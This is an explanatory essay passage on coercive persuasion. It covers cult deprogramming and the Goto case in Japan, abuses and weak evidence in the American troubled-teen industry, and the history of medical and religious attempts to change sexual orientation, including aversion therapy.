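Forcible deprogramming almost stopped in North America after the verdict. Most practitioners turned to exit counselling, in which the group member is free to leave the conversation. The family usually arranges a meeting, and a counsellor, often a former member of a similar group, explains who he is and goes through what he knows about the group and its methods. The member would soon leave if the counsellor burned a picture of the leader, so the counsellor has a reason to avoid such tactics. The meeting still isn't neutral, because the family pays and nearly always hopes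 for one result, and a son may stay only because his mother is crying. He can resist this pressure, though, and come back the next day with answers from his friends in the group.

### Confinement in Japan

In Japan, relatives went on confining members of the Unification Church long after the practice had declined in the United States. They typically rented a flat and fitted it with extra locks. A Protestant minister or a professional deprogrammer then came to argue with the member inside. The church says this happened to more than 4,300 of its followers, but nobody outside the church has confirmed that figure.

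Toru Goto was 31 when his family took him away in September 1995. They held him in flats in Niigata and Tokyo for twelve years and five months. His captivity lasted so long because the family had no plan for ending it unless he renounced his faith, and he never did. They put him out in February 2008, so malnourished that he needed hospital treatment. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, so Goto sued. In 2014 the Tokyo High Court ordered his relatives to pay him 22 million yen, and made a deprogrammer and a pastor liable for part of it. The Supreme Court let the judgment stand the next year.

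Since then the Japanese authorities have acted against the church itself. In 2022 a man whose mother had given it ruinous sums shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, whom he associated with the church. The government investigated the church and asked a court to dissolve it. JURIST's *Japan district court orders disbandment of controversial Unification Church* (2025) reports that the Tokyo District Court agreed because the church's ways of soliciting donations violated other people's rights under the civil code. The High Court upheld the order in March 2026, and it took effect at once. According to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order* (2026), the presiding judge called the order "necessary and inevitable" even given its effect on followers' religious freedom. In June the Supreme Court rejected the church's final appeal. According to Jiji Press'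 *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church*, that court had never before finalised the dissolution of a religious corporation over civil wrongs.

Dissolution takes away the church's status as a religious corporation and its tax advantages, but members may still meet and worship. Critics still think it goes too far. Introvigne, in *Japan's Supreme Court Confirms the Dissolution of the Unification Church*, calls the ruling rushed and thinly reasoned, and blames political pressure and hostile media coverage. Introvigne has long defended new religions, but losing an organisation and its property does harm believers who did nothing wrong. Dissolution is still very different from what Goto's family did, because the courts were judging how the church raised money and did not require anyone to renounce anything.

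### The argument from past manipulation

Deprogrammers said that the group had "psychologically kidnapped" the convert. In Siegel's account, they claimed that they were not doing something to him but undoing what others had done. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. The group obtained the convert's consent by manipulation.
2. A will that manipulation has produced is not the person's own, so the convert's wish to stay has no authority.
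3. Forced intervention restores the convert's own will.
4. Therefore relatives may use force on the convert despite his objections.

Past manipulation can sometimes justify overriding what a person wants now. If someone slips a drug into a woman's drink and she insists on driving home, her friends may take her keys, and they can reasonably say they are acting for the woman she was an hour ago.

Unlike her, a convert usually finds out fairly soon what he has joined, and if he then stays, he seems to have consented after all. Richard Delgado, who made the case for legal deprogramming in a 1977 law review article, answered that a recruit never has full knowledge and full capacity at the same time. According to Anthony, Delgado proposed letting courts order 30 days' confinement for deprogramming after a hearing that only the applicants had to attend. Delgado argued that religious freedom was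 no obstacle because it presupposes freedom of thought, which a brainwashed person lacks.

The claim about manipulation is true of some groups but not all. In *Katz* the converts' testimony showed that recruiters had used another organisation's name and had not mentioned the church or Moon until later. By contrast, Spendlove reports that when a New York judge dismissed charges that two Hare Krishna leaders had imprisoned members by brainwashing them, he noted that nobody had alleged deception.

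The more serious mistake is to infer from a deceptive beginning that the person's will is not their own. Suppose a man lies about his job to get a woman to have dinner with him. She finds out, forgives him, and marries him two years later. Her marriage is no less her own choice because he lied at the start. Robbins similarly argued that even on Delgado's account, deception is not what keeps a recruit in the group, so the case for force depends on mental incapacity. Deception might justify various remedies, Robbins argued, but not forced treatment, which the convert has not consented to either.

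Relatives who claim that a convert has lost the capacity to decide have to prove it, and the evidence for brainwashing does little to support them. Anthony cites a comparison that found no significant difference in intellectual or emotional abilities between current and former members of such groups. Leslie Brown, one of the five converts in *Katz*, had left the church, thought about it for four days, and gone back. Some converts may still lose the capacity to decide, but the law already had a procedure for those cases, and deprogrammers wanted to avoid it.

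Michael Trauscht, a lawyer for the foundation that ran Freedom Ranch, argued that every other freedom depends on freedom of thought. Robbins replied that the converts were asking to practise their religion without interference, not to have their freedom of thought protected. Only something as serious as proven incompetence, Robbins argued, could justify overriding a freedom that people claim in order to protect one they don't.

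It is also unclear how anyone could tell that a convert's will had been taken over. The psychiatrist in *Katz* listed among the converts' symptoms that they would not hold the church responsible for anything bad. By that standard, even a sincere defence of the church would have confirmed the diagnosis, and criticising it would have been a sign of recovery. A fair test of capacity must be one that a believer can pass. An examiner might ask a convert what the group demands of her, what its critics say and what she would lose by staying, and accept that she can weigh these things even if she weighs them badly.

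The church had the same habit. A former member testified in *Katz* that he had learned to blame every doubt on his own inability to appreciate what was right, and Siegel reports that members were told their families' opposition was the work of Satan. Chinese interrogators had likewise treated claims of innocence as insincere. People who reason this way can't learn from the person in front of them that they are wrong.

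If manipulation cancels a person's present wishes, it must do so whoever the manipulator is. A woman who renounces her church after a week in a locked room has been under far more pressure than she met at any recruitment weekend. By the deprogrammers' own reasoning, her renunciation isn't her own, so the church may seize her and undo it, and her parents may then seize her back. Similar doubts arose in real cases. When Barbara Underwood, another of the converts in *Katz*, signed papers accepting a conservatorship, her former lawyers told the court that they could not tell whether she had done so freely. When Jason Scott made peace with his mother in 1996 and settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services, Moxon alleged that Scott must have been coerced, but admitted that he had no proof.

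Scott's and Goto's captors made release depend on what the captives believed. This undercuts a defense that could be made of deprogramming, that it differs from what the group did because the deprogrammer gives the convert information the group had withheld and then lets her go. The difference would be real if hearing the information were enough for release. In practice, the parents' confidence usually came from thinking that the church was false or harmful. They may have been right, but they were then relying on the truth of their own view, and the church was just as sure of its own.

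This is also why deprogrammers could not claim to be restoring anyone's choice. A person whose capacity to choose has come back may choose the group again, and somebody who only wanted to restore that capacity would have to count this as a success. In Buford's last stage, however, the convert was supposed to think as an opponent of the group. The people whose relatives went to Patrick had very different beliefs and ties, and their cases had in common only that a relative disapproved. The couple who paid him $27,000 wanted him to deprogram their 35-year-old daughter, Susan Wirth, from left-wing activism, including a campaign against the death penalty. In 1990 an Amish man hired him to bring back his wife, who had joined a more liberal sect. In 1981 the parents of Stephanie Riethmiller went to Patrick about her relationship with a woman, and he referred them to deprogrammers who, she testified,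 held her for a week while one of them harangued her about the evils of homosexuality. A jury acquitted Patrick over this.

Finally, relatives and courts had gentler ways to respond. The judges in *Katz* pointed out that parents could go to the police if a group was using duress or physical restraint, and could use mental health law if their child was deteriorating. Anthony recommended voluntary counselling that did not assume the convert had been brainwashed, and noted that fear of abduction made many converts avoid their families. Robbins wanted officials to look at the groups' finances and business dealings. The California Supreme Court later let Molko sue for fraud. The majority held that the state must leave religious beliefs alone but may restrict religiously motivated conduct, as the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* explains. Fraud suits mostly help people who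 have already left, so they would not have satisfied parents whose daughter was happy in the group.

### One recruit and four responses

Two friendly strangers invite Ruth, a hypothetical 22-year-old student, to dinner and tell her that they run an environmental project. She goes on a weekend retreat and then a longer one. After three weeks somebody mentions that the project belongs to a church, but she stays. Four months later she has dropped out of university, sleeps five hours a night and spends her days raising money. She rings her parents on Sundays and says she has never been happier, but they can prove that the recruiters lied.

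They could start by sending her evidence of the lie, the church's accounts and a letter from someone who left. They would be entitled to do this even if nobody had deceived her, since adults may try to change one another's minds. The deception gives them another reason, because she made her first decisions on false information and is owed a correction. What they send should be accurate, and they should let her show it to her friends in the church. If the church intercepts the letters, that is much better evidence against it than a glassy smile.

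Her parents could also invite her to meet an exit counsellor. Here the earlier manipulation justifies some persistence. They can fairly say that she has only ever considered this decision among people who wanted one answer, and ask her to spend three days away from those people. But they have to tell her who will be there and why. If they bring her home by pretending that her grandmother is dying, they are deceiving her as the recruiters did, and they give her a good reason to trust the church more than her family.

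A brief separation ordered by a court is the hardest of the four to judge. John Stuart Mill thought that if a man is about to step on to an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. That argument does not justify confining Ruth for three days to make sure she knows about the lie, because her parents can warn her by telephone. Once she knows about it, the lie no longer justifies confining her. Strong evidence that she cannot now understand or weigh what people tell her could justify it, but a judge would have to hear that evidence with Ruth present and with a lawyer of her own.

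If the church would not let anyone speak to Ruth, a judge could reasonably order it to produce her and then talk to her alone. A federal judge did something close to this in 1979, when the parents of a young man, Daniel Eyink, had taken him from the Cincinnati restaurant where he worked and were seeking a conservatorship. The judge spoke to Eyink, concluded that he had joined his religious community freely, and ended the case. An interview like that takes an afternoon. If it left serious doubt about Ruth's capacity, a few days with an independent doctor might be defensible, provided that the order had a fixed end date and she went free then, whatever she believed. Delgado's 30 days of deprogramming would fail both conditions if the people holding her could ask for more time whenever she still disagreed with them.

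Lastly, her parents could hire someone to abduct her. The recruiters' lie does nothing to justify this. Only an immediate threat to her life, with no time to call for help, could justify it, as at Jonestown on its last day. In that case her parents could pull her out even if the group had always been honest with her, but they would have to take her to a hospital or the police. They would have no reason to confine her and argue with her about theology.

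## What happened to teenagers sent away to be reformed?

Ruth's parents had few lawful ways to hold her because she was 22. If she had been 16, they could have paid strangers to take her from her bed to a locked school in another state, and usually no judge or doctor would have had to agree. Companies have sold this service to American parents for decades. They promise to change a teenager's character as well as stop drug use or truancy, and several of their methods come from a commune for heroin addicts.

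### From Synanon to the wilderness

Charles Dederich, a recovering alcoholic, founded the commune Synanon in California in 1958. Its members regularly played what they called the Game, in which they sat in a circle and attacked one person at a time for his lies and excuses. Most of the early members were adults who had come by choice and could leave.

Art Barker opened the Seed in Florida in 1970 and used group confrontation on teenagers sent by their parents or the courts. They spent their days in the group and slept in the homes of families whose children were further along in the program. In 1976 a group of Florida parents, some of whom had put their children through the Seed, founded Straight, which kept both practices and took them to other states. Straight sometimes held adults too. In 1983 a federal jury awarded $220,000 to Fred Collins, a 19-year-old student whom staff had held for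 months after he went there to visit his brother.

Mel Wasserman, a furniture dealer who knew Synanon's methods, founded CEDU in California in 1967. He turned the Game into "raps", held several times a week, and added all-night sessions. CEDU was also a boarding school, so it could charge school fees and appeal to parents who would never have sent a child to a drug programme. It was one of the four places that held Paris Hilton.

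The World Wide Association of Specialty Programs, a Utah network that also had schools in Jamaica, Mexico and Samoa, was less influenced by Synanon. Its founder, Robert Lichfield, had worked at Provo Canyon School, where Hilton was later held, and his schools used a similar system of points and levels. A former trainer from Lifespring, which sold intense self-improvement courses to adults, supplied the group seminars.

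Wilderness therapy grew out of survival courses that Brigham Young University in Utah ran for its students in the 1960s. Private operators later sold long desert hikes to parents as treatment, and their staff took the methods from one company to the next. Kutz and O'Connell (2007), in *Residential Treatment Programs*, traced some of these careers for the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. In 1990, a 15-year-old died at a programme just opened by a former administrator of Challenger, a Utah company. A 16-year-old girl died at Challenger the next month. Two other former Challenger employees started a programme where a boy died in 1994. Challenger's owner was acquitted of negligent homicide but listed on Utah's register of child abusers, and opened more programmes in other states and abroad.

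### How the programmes worked

The mother of the girl who died at Challenger feared her daughter would run away if she heard about the plan, so she paid about $4,415, in 2007 dollars, for two people to come to the house at 4 a.m. and take her daughter to the desert. Many parents have used such transport services. Teenagers often learn of the decision from the strangers in their bedroom, and they can find it hard to forgive their parents for their part in it.

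After a teenager arrived, staff typically controlled what she could tell anyone outside. They read her letters, and many programmes warned parents that she would invent stories of mistreatment to get home. In wilderness programmes she also kept a journal, which staff read as part of her therapy.

Teenagers had to earn back ordinary freedoms. Straight had five phases. In the first, a teenager lived with another family and did not go to school. He returned home in the second phase and to school in the third. Lichfield's schools had six levels, with points for good conduct and a good attitude. Teenagers on the lowest levels could not phone their parents, while those on the upper levels helped supervise and punish the others.

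In the groups, teenagers had to confess to drug use, sex and lies, and accuse one another of holding back. Chinese prisons had used much the same method. A teenager went home when the staff judged that she had changed, unless her parents' money ran out or she turned 18 first. An Associated Press investigation describes a girl called Kate, whose third institution was a facility in Utah. She said that when she panicked in the dark there, three employees held her face down on the carpet for what seemed like an hour. She spent most of her adolescence in institutions, until she was old enough to sign herself out.

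Suppose a boy who has smoked cannabis four times arrives at a programme like Straight. If he says that he has no drug problem, the group calls this denial and he stays in the first phase. If he invents an addiction and weeps about it, he moves up. The staff would see the same confessions and progress whether the programme was changing teenagers or only teaching them what to say. When he goes home, he may be polite and grateful because he knows that his parents can send him away again.

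The companies that ran these programmes could easily explain away failures. If a teenager relapsed, they could say that he had not worked hard enough at the programme, or, if his parents had taken him out early, that they had given in to him. If he complained, they could say he was manipulating his parents. A company that reasoned like this could run for years without finding out whether it helped anyone.

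Some of the teenagers in the GAO's cases died because of the same suspicion. Staff had learned to treat every complaint as a trick, so they could not recognise a real one. On one hike, a 15-year-old girl who had been vomiting water died of dehydration after staff thought she was faking illness. When a 14-year-old boy collapsed in the heat, a staff member hid behind a tree for ten minutes to see whether he was pretending. Staff made a 16-year-old with a perforated ulcer hike for about 20 days, during which he lost nearly a fifth of his body weight.

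### Three federal inquiries

The staff of Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee on constitutional rights gave Congress an early warning about behaviour modification programmes that the federal government funded, ran or approved. In their 651-page study, *Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification* (1974), they found that several departments were supporting such work without effective rules or review. They likened the methods of the Seed, a programme that had received federal money, to the brainwashing of prisoners in the Korean War. The comparison is better evidence of how the Seed treated teenagers than of whether it changed them, since Edgar Schein had found that the indoctrination in Korea was not very effective.

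In 2007, Kutz and O'Connell investigated abuse in programmes for teenagers for the US Government Accountability Office. They interviewed experts and searched court records, websites and a federal database to which states reported voluntarily. They found thousands of allegations from 1990 to 2007, involving both public and private programmes. In 2005 alone, 33 states reported 1,619 staff members involved in incidents of abuse. Kutz and O'Connell stressed that an allegation is not proof, and they could not say how many of the incidents happened in private programmes because nobody collected national figures.

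They also examined ten deaths in private programmes between 1990 and 2004, all from closed court cases. Most involved serious mismanagement, including untrained staff, missing radios and first aid kits, and too little food. In one programme, teenagers had to exercise hard on a daily diet of one apple, one carrot and some beans. Because these deaths were all chosen from court cases, they can show how teenagers died but not how often. There is still no official count of deaths. Unsilenced, a group of former residents, has compiled a list of 399 deaths allegedly linked to treatment facilities, according to MindSite News (2024).

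The Senate Finance Committee's 2024 report, *Warehouses of Neglect*, mostly covered a different group from the teenagers in the GAO's ten cases. Those teenagers had gone to private programmes, often at their parents' expense, while many of the children in the Senate report were in foster care or on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. In 2022, 34,000 children were placed through foster care, according to the committee's correspondence with the Justice Department (Senate Finance Committee, 2024). The committee's staff spent two years on the inquiry, reading 25,000 pages of documents from four large companies, interviewing dozens of experts and visiting facilities (Fitzgerald and Tiano, 2024). They reported sexual abuse, deaths under restraint, and bills for therapy that children never received.

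The committee concluded that the risk of harm was "endemic to the operating model". A company typically gets a fixed daily rate for each child, so it makes more money by hiring fewer staff and paying them less. Jay Ripley, who founded one of the four companies, told university students in 2015 that "you can make money in this business if you control staffing."

Universal Health Services, the largest of the companies, said the investigators had built a false narrative out of incidents that were "extremely rare". Child Welfare Monitor's *A disappointing report from the Senate Finance Committee* (2024) points out that the committee picked companies that already had a history of abuse allegations. The inquiry therefore can't establish how rare such incidents are. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on the sample, but incentives can't be the whole explanation. Devereux, the only non-profit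 among the four, has no shareholders to pay, yet the *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported in 2020 that dozens of children had been raped in its facilities. Isolation and weak supervision make abuse easier in any facility, whether or not it is run for profit.

### Do any of these programmes work?

Evidence of abuse doesn't show whether a programme works. Abuse would be a reason to reform an effective treatment, and a programme might be useless even without it. To find out whether a programme works, researchers have to compare teenagers who attended it with similar teenagers who did not. They have done this much more often for young offenders than for teenagers whose parents pay to send them.

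Correctional boot camps put offenders through military drill and hard exercise, usually in place of prison or probation. In a 2005 review, David Wilson, Doris MacKenzie and Fawn Mitchell combined 43 comparisons between boot camps and other sentences, for both juveniles and adults. On average, people sent to boot camp were just as likely to offend again as those given other sentences. Few of the studies assigned people at random, but an effect large enough to justify the method would probably have appeared in the results.

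In "Scared Straight" visits, which last a few hours, prisoners shout at teenagers and describe prison life to frighten them out of crime. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues found nine randomised trials involving nearly 1,000 young people. In the seven trials they could combine, the visits raised the odds of a later offence by roughly 70%. Many of the adults who ran the visits were sure they worked, probably because frightened teenagers looked reformed right after a visit.

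There are far fewer trials of residential treatment. In a study reported in 1998, Patricia Chamberlain and John Reid randomly assigned 79 boys with serious records of offending to either group care or specially trained foster families. Over the following year, 41% of the boys in foster families had no new criminal referrals, compared with 7% of those in group care. This is strong evidence against group care for boys like these, but it doesn't show that group care would be wrong for a suicidal girl with no criminal record. The GAO's *Child Welfare* (2026) also notes that young people in group settings tend to do worse than those in foster homes. This comparison is weaker evidence because agencies often send the most troubled children to group homes.

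Most studies of private wilderness therapy report that teenagers improve, but they usually measure the same teenagers before and after, with no comparison group. Parents tend to send a child away when things are at their worst, so some improvement is likely whatever they do. The teenagers also fill in the questionnaires knowing what their parents and the staff hope to read. Paul Lanier, a professor of social work who supported the Senate committee's conclusions, contrasted its evidence of harm with "a lack of scientific evidence supporting residential treatment". In January 2026, he and others were still holding a session on how to study the subject, *Developing a Research Framework for Improving Residential Psychiatric Treatment* (Lanier, Graaf and colleagues, 2026).

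### What parents can reasonably claim

Some parents have good reasons to send a child away. Imagine a 15-year-old who has overdosed twice and climbs out of the window at night to buy more pills. She skips her weekly therapy, the hospital discharges her after five days, and the nearest intensive programme has a four-month waiting list. Her parents are legally responsible for her, and they would be negligent if they simply respected her wishes. The National Association for Behavioral Healthcare (2024), a trade body, calls residential care "often life-saving". The GAO did not test that claim, and it may be true for some teenagers.

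The law gives such parents broad authority. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that parents may commit a child to a state mental hospital without a court hearing. But it required later reviews and an examination by a neutral person, such as a doctor, who could refuse admission. A private programme that admits a child on her parents' signature and a deposit may have no comparable check.

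The danger to the girl justifies keeping her somewhere against her will until the danger has passed, but only if the place is safe and has people who can treat her. One 14-year-old in the GAO's cases had attempted suicide twice before his parents enrolled him in a programme in West Virginia. The programme had no suicide prevention plan. He injured himself on the fifth day, staff did nothing effective, and he killed himself on the sixth.

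The danger does not justify reading her letters to keep complaints from reaching her parents either, since they need to know if someone is hurting her. If she is no longer at risk, she should go home, even if she is still sullen and thinks the groups are stupid. Keeping her until her attitude improves is a different aim, and her overdose does not give the programme authority to pursue it.

Many teenagers were never in that much danger. The parents of the boy with the ulcer had worried about minor drug use, poor schoolwork and new friends. They took out a second mortgage to pay for the programme because the brochure "looked great", and did not know that the programme's founders had worked for Challenger. Parents' authority over a child depends on their ability to judge what is good for the child, so companies that mislead parents undermine that authority. In 2008 GAO investigators phoned programmes,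 posing as parents of invented teenagers, to look for deceptive marketing.

### The law since 2024

The *Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act* (2024) became law on 23 December 2024, after years of campaigning by Hilton and other former residents. It requires the health department to seek a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine within 45 days, but sets no rules for programmes. The Academies are to report on abuse, deaths, funding and regulation within three years, and then every two years for a decade. An earlier version of the act would also have set up a federal working group, according to the child welfare organisation CWLA.

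Even the study has stalled, with the department "unable to initiate" it "at this time", according to an undated *Statement on Implementation of the Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act Study* from the programmes' trade association, NATSAP. The delay matters because data on abuse are lacking. In June 2024 the department's inspector general found that many states were not tracking how often children in foster care facilities were abused or improperly restrained, the Associated Press reported in *States fail to track abuses in foster care facilities*. The GAO had run into much the same problem 17 years earlier.

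Most of the rules for these programmes come from the states. A 2021 Utah law restricts restraint and seclusion and guarantees residents weekly confidential contact with their families, which makes abuse harder to hide. In 2024, North Carolina revoked the licence of Trails Carolina, a wilderness programme, after a 12-year-old boy suffocated there on his first night. But states also run their own facilities, and in July 2026 Nebraska's child welfare inspector general described a pattern of alleged sexual abuse at the state's youth treatment centres, according to Voices for Children (2026).

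Former residents have also gone to court. Straight Arrow News' *Paris Hilton's Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act* describes a proposed federal class action on behalf of former students of the Hyde School in Maine, which alleges systematic abuse and breaches of child labour law at the school. *Troubled Teen Industry in Illinois Roiled By Sexual Assault Charges* (Levine, 2026) covers suits that accuse Universal Health Services of widespread sexual assault in its facilities, and a new bill to tighten oversight and pay for care closer to home. Damages can make neglect expensive, but courts can usually award them only after a child has been hurt.

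## How did attempts to change sexual orientation begin and lose their standing?

Attempts to change sexual orientation began in medicine. Doctors and psychologists invented most of the early methods, used them in public hospitals and published the results in leading journals. Their professions then withdrew their support in stages. American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness in 1973, and electric shocks fell out of favour over the following decade. Most professional bodies waited until the late 1990s or later to declare that no treatment had been shown to work, although a few of the doctors who had tried hardest had reached that conclusion long before.

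### Hypnosis, surgery and psychoanalysis

For centuries, churches and courts had treated sex between men as a sin or a crime. In 1886 the psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing described homosexuality as a "degenerative" disorder that people could be born with. In *Out of DSM*, Drescher (2015) credits him with spreading this view among doctors.

Doctors who considered homosexuality a disorder tried to cure it. In 1889 Albert von Schrenck-Notzing, a Munich physician, told a congress in Paris that he had made a homosexual man heterosexual with 45 sessions of hypnosis and some visits to a brothel. From 1916 the Viennese surgeon Robert Lichtenstern implanted tissue from other men's testicles in homosexual patients, on the theory that their own glands caused their homosexuality. The first reports were enthusiastic, but other surgeons could not repeat the results.

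Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, was much less hopeful. He thought that everyone was born with bisexual tendencies and that adult homosexuality came from arrested development. In 1920, after failing to change a young woman whose parents had brought her to him, he wrote that converting a homosexual was not much more promising than converting a heterosexual, which nobody tried "for good practical reasons". In 1935 he told an American mother that homosexuality was "nothing to be ashamed of, no vice, no degradation" and was not an illness. He still thought that something had stopped her son from developing fully, but he did not promise a cure.

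After Freud died in 1939, most American analysts took the opposite view. Sandor Rado, a Hungarian émigré, taught that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that homosexuals had a phobia of the other sex, caused by poor parenting. Since analysts believed they could treat phobias, a cure seemed possible again. In 1962 Irving Bieber and colleagues reported that 29 of 106 homosexual men in analysis had become exclusively heterosexual. The men's own analysts had supplied the information, and about half the 29 had been bisexual to begin with. Drescher notes that nobody ever properly verified such claims. The British psychiatrist Desmond Curran had meanwhile compared 25 men who had received intensive psychotherapy with 25 who had received none. After a long follow-up, he found no significant difference between the two groups in the strength of their homosexual feelings.

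The analysts were nevertheless very influential in 1952, when the American Psychiatric Association published the first edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, a list of the conditions it considered mental disorders. The association classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and in 1968 moved it to "sexual deviation". The theories behind this were based largely on people who had sought treatment, and in some cases on prisoners, so they revealed little about other gay people.

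### How aversion therapy worked

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had shown that if a dog repeatedly hears a buzzer before it is fed, it will eventually salivate at the buzzer alone. Behaviour therapists believed that people learned many unwanted habits in much the same way and could unlearn them without searching for a cause in childhood. In aversion therapy, they paired the thing a patient desired with pain or nausea. American psychiatrists had used it on alcoholics in the 1930s.

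In one version of aversion therapy, staff injected the patient with apomorphine, a drug that causes vomiting, and showed him pictures of men as he became sick. Hospitals sometimes kept men in a room for days, played them recordings that described their homosexuality with contempt, and left them lying in their own vomit. For *Nurses and subordination* (2013), Dickinson, Cook and colleagues interviewed 15 nurses who had given treatments for "sexual deviation". Some had thought their job was simply to follow orders.

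The psychologist Philip Feldman and the psychiatrist Malcolm MacCulloch, who ran the Manchester programme that treated Pauline Collier, used electric shocks instead. Most of their patients were men, for whom the pictures were the reverse of Collier's. A patient got a shock if he looked at a picture of a man for too long, and could avoid it by switching to one of a woman. This was meant to teach him to associate men with anxiety and women with relief. Sometimes he got a shock whatever he did, because the researchers believed unpredictability would prevent a relapse. Patients had 18 to 20 sessions on average, each lasting 20 to 25 minutes.

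Feldman and MacCulloch regarded all their patients as volunteers. Patients chose the pictures, set the strength of the shock and could walk out. But of the 43 people in their first trial, eleven came by court order and seven after a court appearance, according to a history published by the University of Birmingham (2022), which later employed both men and has apologised for its part in their work. Two came under pressure from a wife or girlfriend, and doctors had originally referred four for psychiatric illness. The other 19 came "entirely on own accord", but any sex between men was still a crime in England, so even they were choosing between treatment, celibacy and breaking the law.

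### What the practitioners reported

MacCulloch and Feldman (1967), in *Aversion therapy in management of 43 homosexuals*, reported that 36 patients completed the treatment, 25 improved significantly, and the results held up over a year. They rated patients on the Kinsey scale, which runs from 0 (exclusively heterosexual) to 6 (exclusively homosexual). Of the 25 who improved, 23 ended at 0 or 1.

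These ratings depended heavily on what patients told their therapists. In interviews after each session, the therapists nodded or made encouraging remarks when a patient described signs of improvement. Men who had come through the courts had a clear reason to report improvement, and the reported successes included Collier, whom the shocks had not changed. The treatment also seemed to work best on patients who had previously been attracted to the other sex. Some of them may have been bisexual and changed only which attractions they acted on or talked about.

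Kurt Freund, a psychiatrist in Prague, invented a device to help the Czechoslovak army catch men who were pretending to be gay to avoid conscription. It measured arousal from changes in air pressure around the penis. In the 1950s he gave gay men aversion therapy with nausea-inducing drugs, along with testosterone and pictures of women, and then used the device to measure their responses. Williams, Marks and Pick report in *Can our sexual desires be transformed?* that the men still responded to pictures of men. A few had successful marriages, but none said that his attraction to men had lessened. Freund gave up on changing people and lobbied the Communist Party to change the law instead. Czechoslovakia decriminalised homosexuality in 1961.

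In Sydney, Neil McConaghy also measured physical arousal and got a more favourable result. McConaghy, Proctor and Barr (1972) summarised an earlier trial in which homosexual drive seemed weaker a year after treatment, but the evidence for increased heterosexual feeling was less consistent. Some men can deliberately suppress their arousal, so the measurements do not establish that desire had faded.

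### How homosexuality left the manual

Psychiatrists had defended the diagnosis by saying that homosexual men were severely disturbed. The American psychologist Evelyn Hooker tested this in a study published in 1957. She gave 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, personality tests such as the Rorschach, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. She asked experts to assess the results without telling them which men were which. The experts rated the two groups as equally well adjusted, and they could not pick out the homosexual men from their inkblot tests. Because the study excluded psychiatric patients, it could not show how common mental illness was among gay men. But if homosexuality were itself an illness, all gay men would be ill, and 30 healthy men were enough to refute that.

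Most psychiatrists ignored this work until activists forced them to discuss it. Some earlier gay organisations had accepted the idea that homosexuality was an illness because it seemed kinder than calling it a sin. After the Stonewall riots of 1969, when patrons of a New York gay bar fought back against a police raid, a more confident movement blamed psychiatrists for much of the stigma. *The weight of harm* recalls that in 1970 activists disrupted McConaghy's talk on aversion therapy at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting. The same year, Feldman showed a film of a treatment session to about 140 people at a conference in Los Angeles. Protesters shouted "Barbarism!" and the meeting broke up into small groups of psychologists and activists arguing about it.

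The Association then invited activists to speak. At its 1972 meeting, John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who feared for his career, appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" and described how his profession treated people like him. Meanwhile, a committee was considering what made something a mental disorder. Robert Spitzer, who much later published a disputed study of people who said they had changed orientation, reviewed the other diagnoses. He concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or impaired people's ability to function, and that homosexuality did not. On 15 December 1973, the Association's board voted to remove homosexuality from its list of mental disorders.

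Psychoanalysts who objected petitioned for a referendum, and in 1974, 58% of about 10,000 voting members upheld the board's decision. Opponents have complained ever since that a vote cannot decide a scientific question. They are right that no single discovery prompted the change, but the older diagnosis had not rested on one either. *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012) traces the change to the protests. The protests led psychiatrists to ask for evidence that they should have asked for in 1952. Researchers can find out whether gay people are distressed or function badly, but they also need a definition of disorder to decide whether those findings amount to one.

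### Why treatment continued after 1973

The board replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", which covered people who were distressed by their homosexuality and wanted to change. A therapist could therefore agree that homosexuality was not an illness and still have a diagnosis under which to treat it. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. The Association renamed the category in 1980 and dropped it in 1987.

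Many therapists had by now turned against shocks. In 1967, a doctor had already written to the *British Medical Journal* asking why enthusiasts should not extend the Manchester treatment to promiscuity and adultery. In 1974, MacCulloch himself denounced using aversion techniques to change sexuality. Feldman continued to defend treating people who asked for it, while the psychologist Charles Silverstein told him that therapists should refuse even those requests.

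In 1977 Sheelah James and colleagues at Hollymoor Hospital in Birmingham reported that they had tried the Manchester method and could not reproduce its success. Far more of their patients dropped out than in Manchester, and they suspected that other doctors had screened Feldman and MacCulloch's patients before referring them, as Burroway (2016) explains in *Today In History, 1967*. James lost confidence in the shocks, but she still believed that a therapist could change someone's orientation and went on to recommend a treatment that used hypnosis.

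### Reparative therapy and Exodus International

As mainstream therapists lost interest, religious groups took over much of the work. They did not need a diagnosis, because they thought homosexual acts were wrong whether or not they were a symptom of a disorder. In 1976 several small Christian ministries founded Exodus International at a conference in California. Its members ran support groups, and in its early years it taught that gay people could become straight through prayer and counselling, according to Baptist Standard's *Exodus International shuts down, president apologizes*. Two men involved in its founding, Michael Bussee and Gary Cooper, fell in love with each other and left in 1979. Exodus kept growing, and by 2013 it was a network of 260 churches and the largest organisation of its kind in the United States, according to *'Gay cure' Christian ministry closes down after its leader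 apologises* (Walker and Anderson, 2013).

The Californian psychologist Joseph Nicolosi gave the movement a theory in a 1991 book on what he called reparative therapy. He argued that a boy who feels rejected by his father protects himself by turning away from him, and so never comes to feel securely masculine. In Nicolosi's view, the boy is sexually drawn to men as an adult because he is trying to repair that loss. Nicolosi therefore encouraged clients to see their attractions as an unmet need for male affection, and to meet it through the therapist's approval and close, non-sexual friendships with other men. Meeting that need was supposed to make the attraction fade. In 1992 he and two psychiatrists, including Charles Socarides, a leading opponent of the 1973 decision, founded an association for therapists who offered such treatment.

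The theory appealed to religious parents and clients because it treated homosexuality as an injury that nobody had chosen, though it also told parents that they had caused it. The evidence that parents were the cause was poor. Alan Bell and colleagues interviewed nearly 1,000 gay people and about 500 heterosexuals for a study published in 1981, and found that relationships with parents explained very little. Some gay men do remember distant fathers, but a father may also withdraw because his son already seems different.

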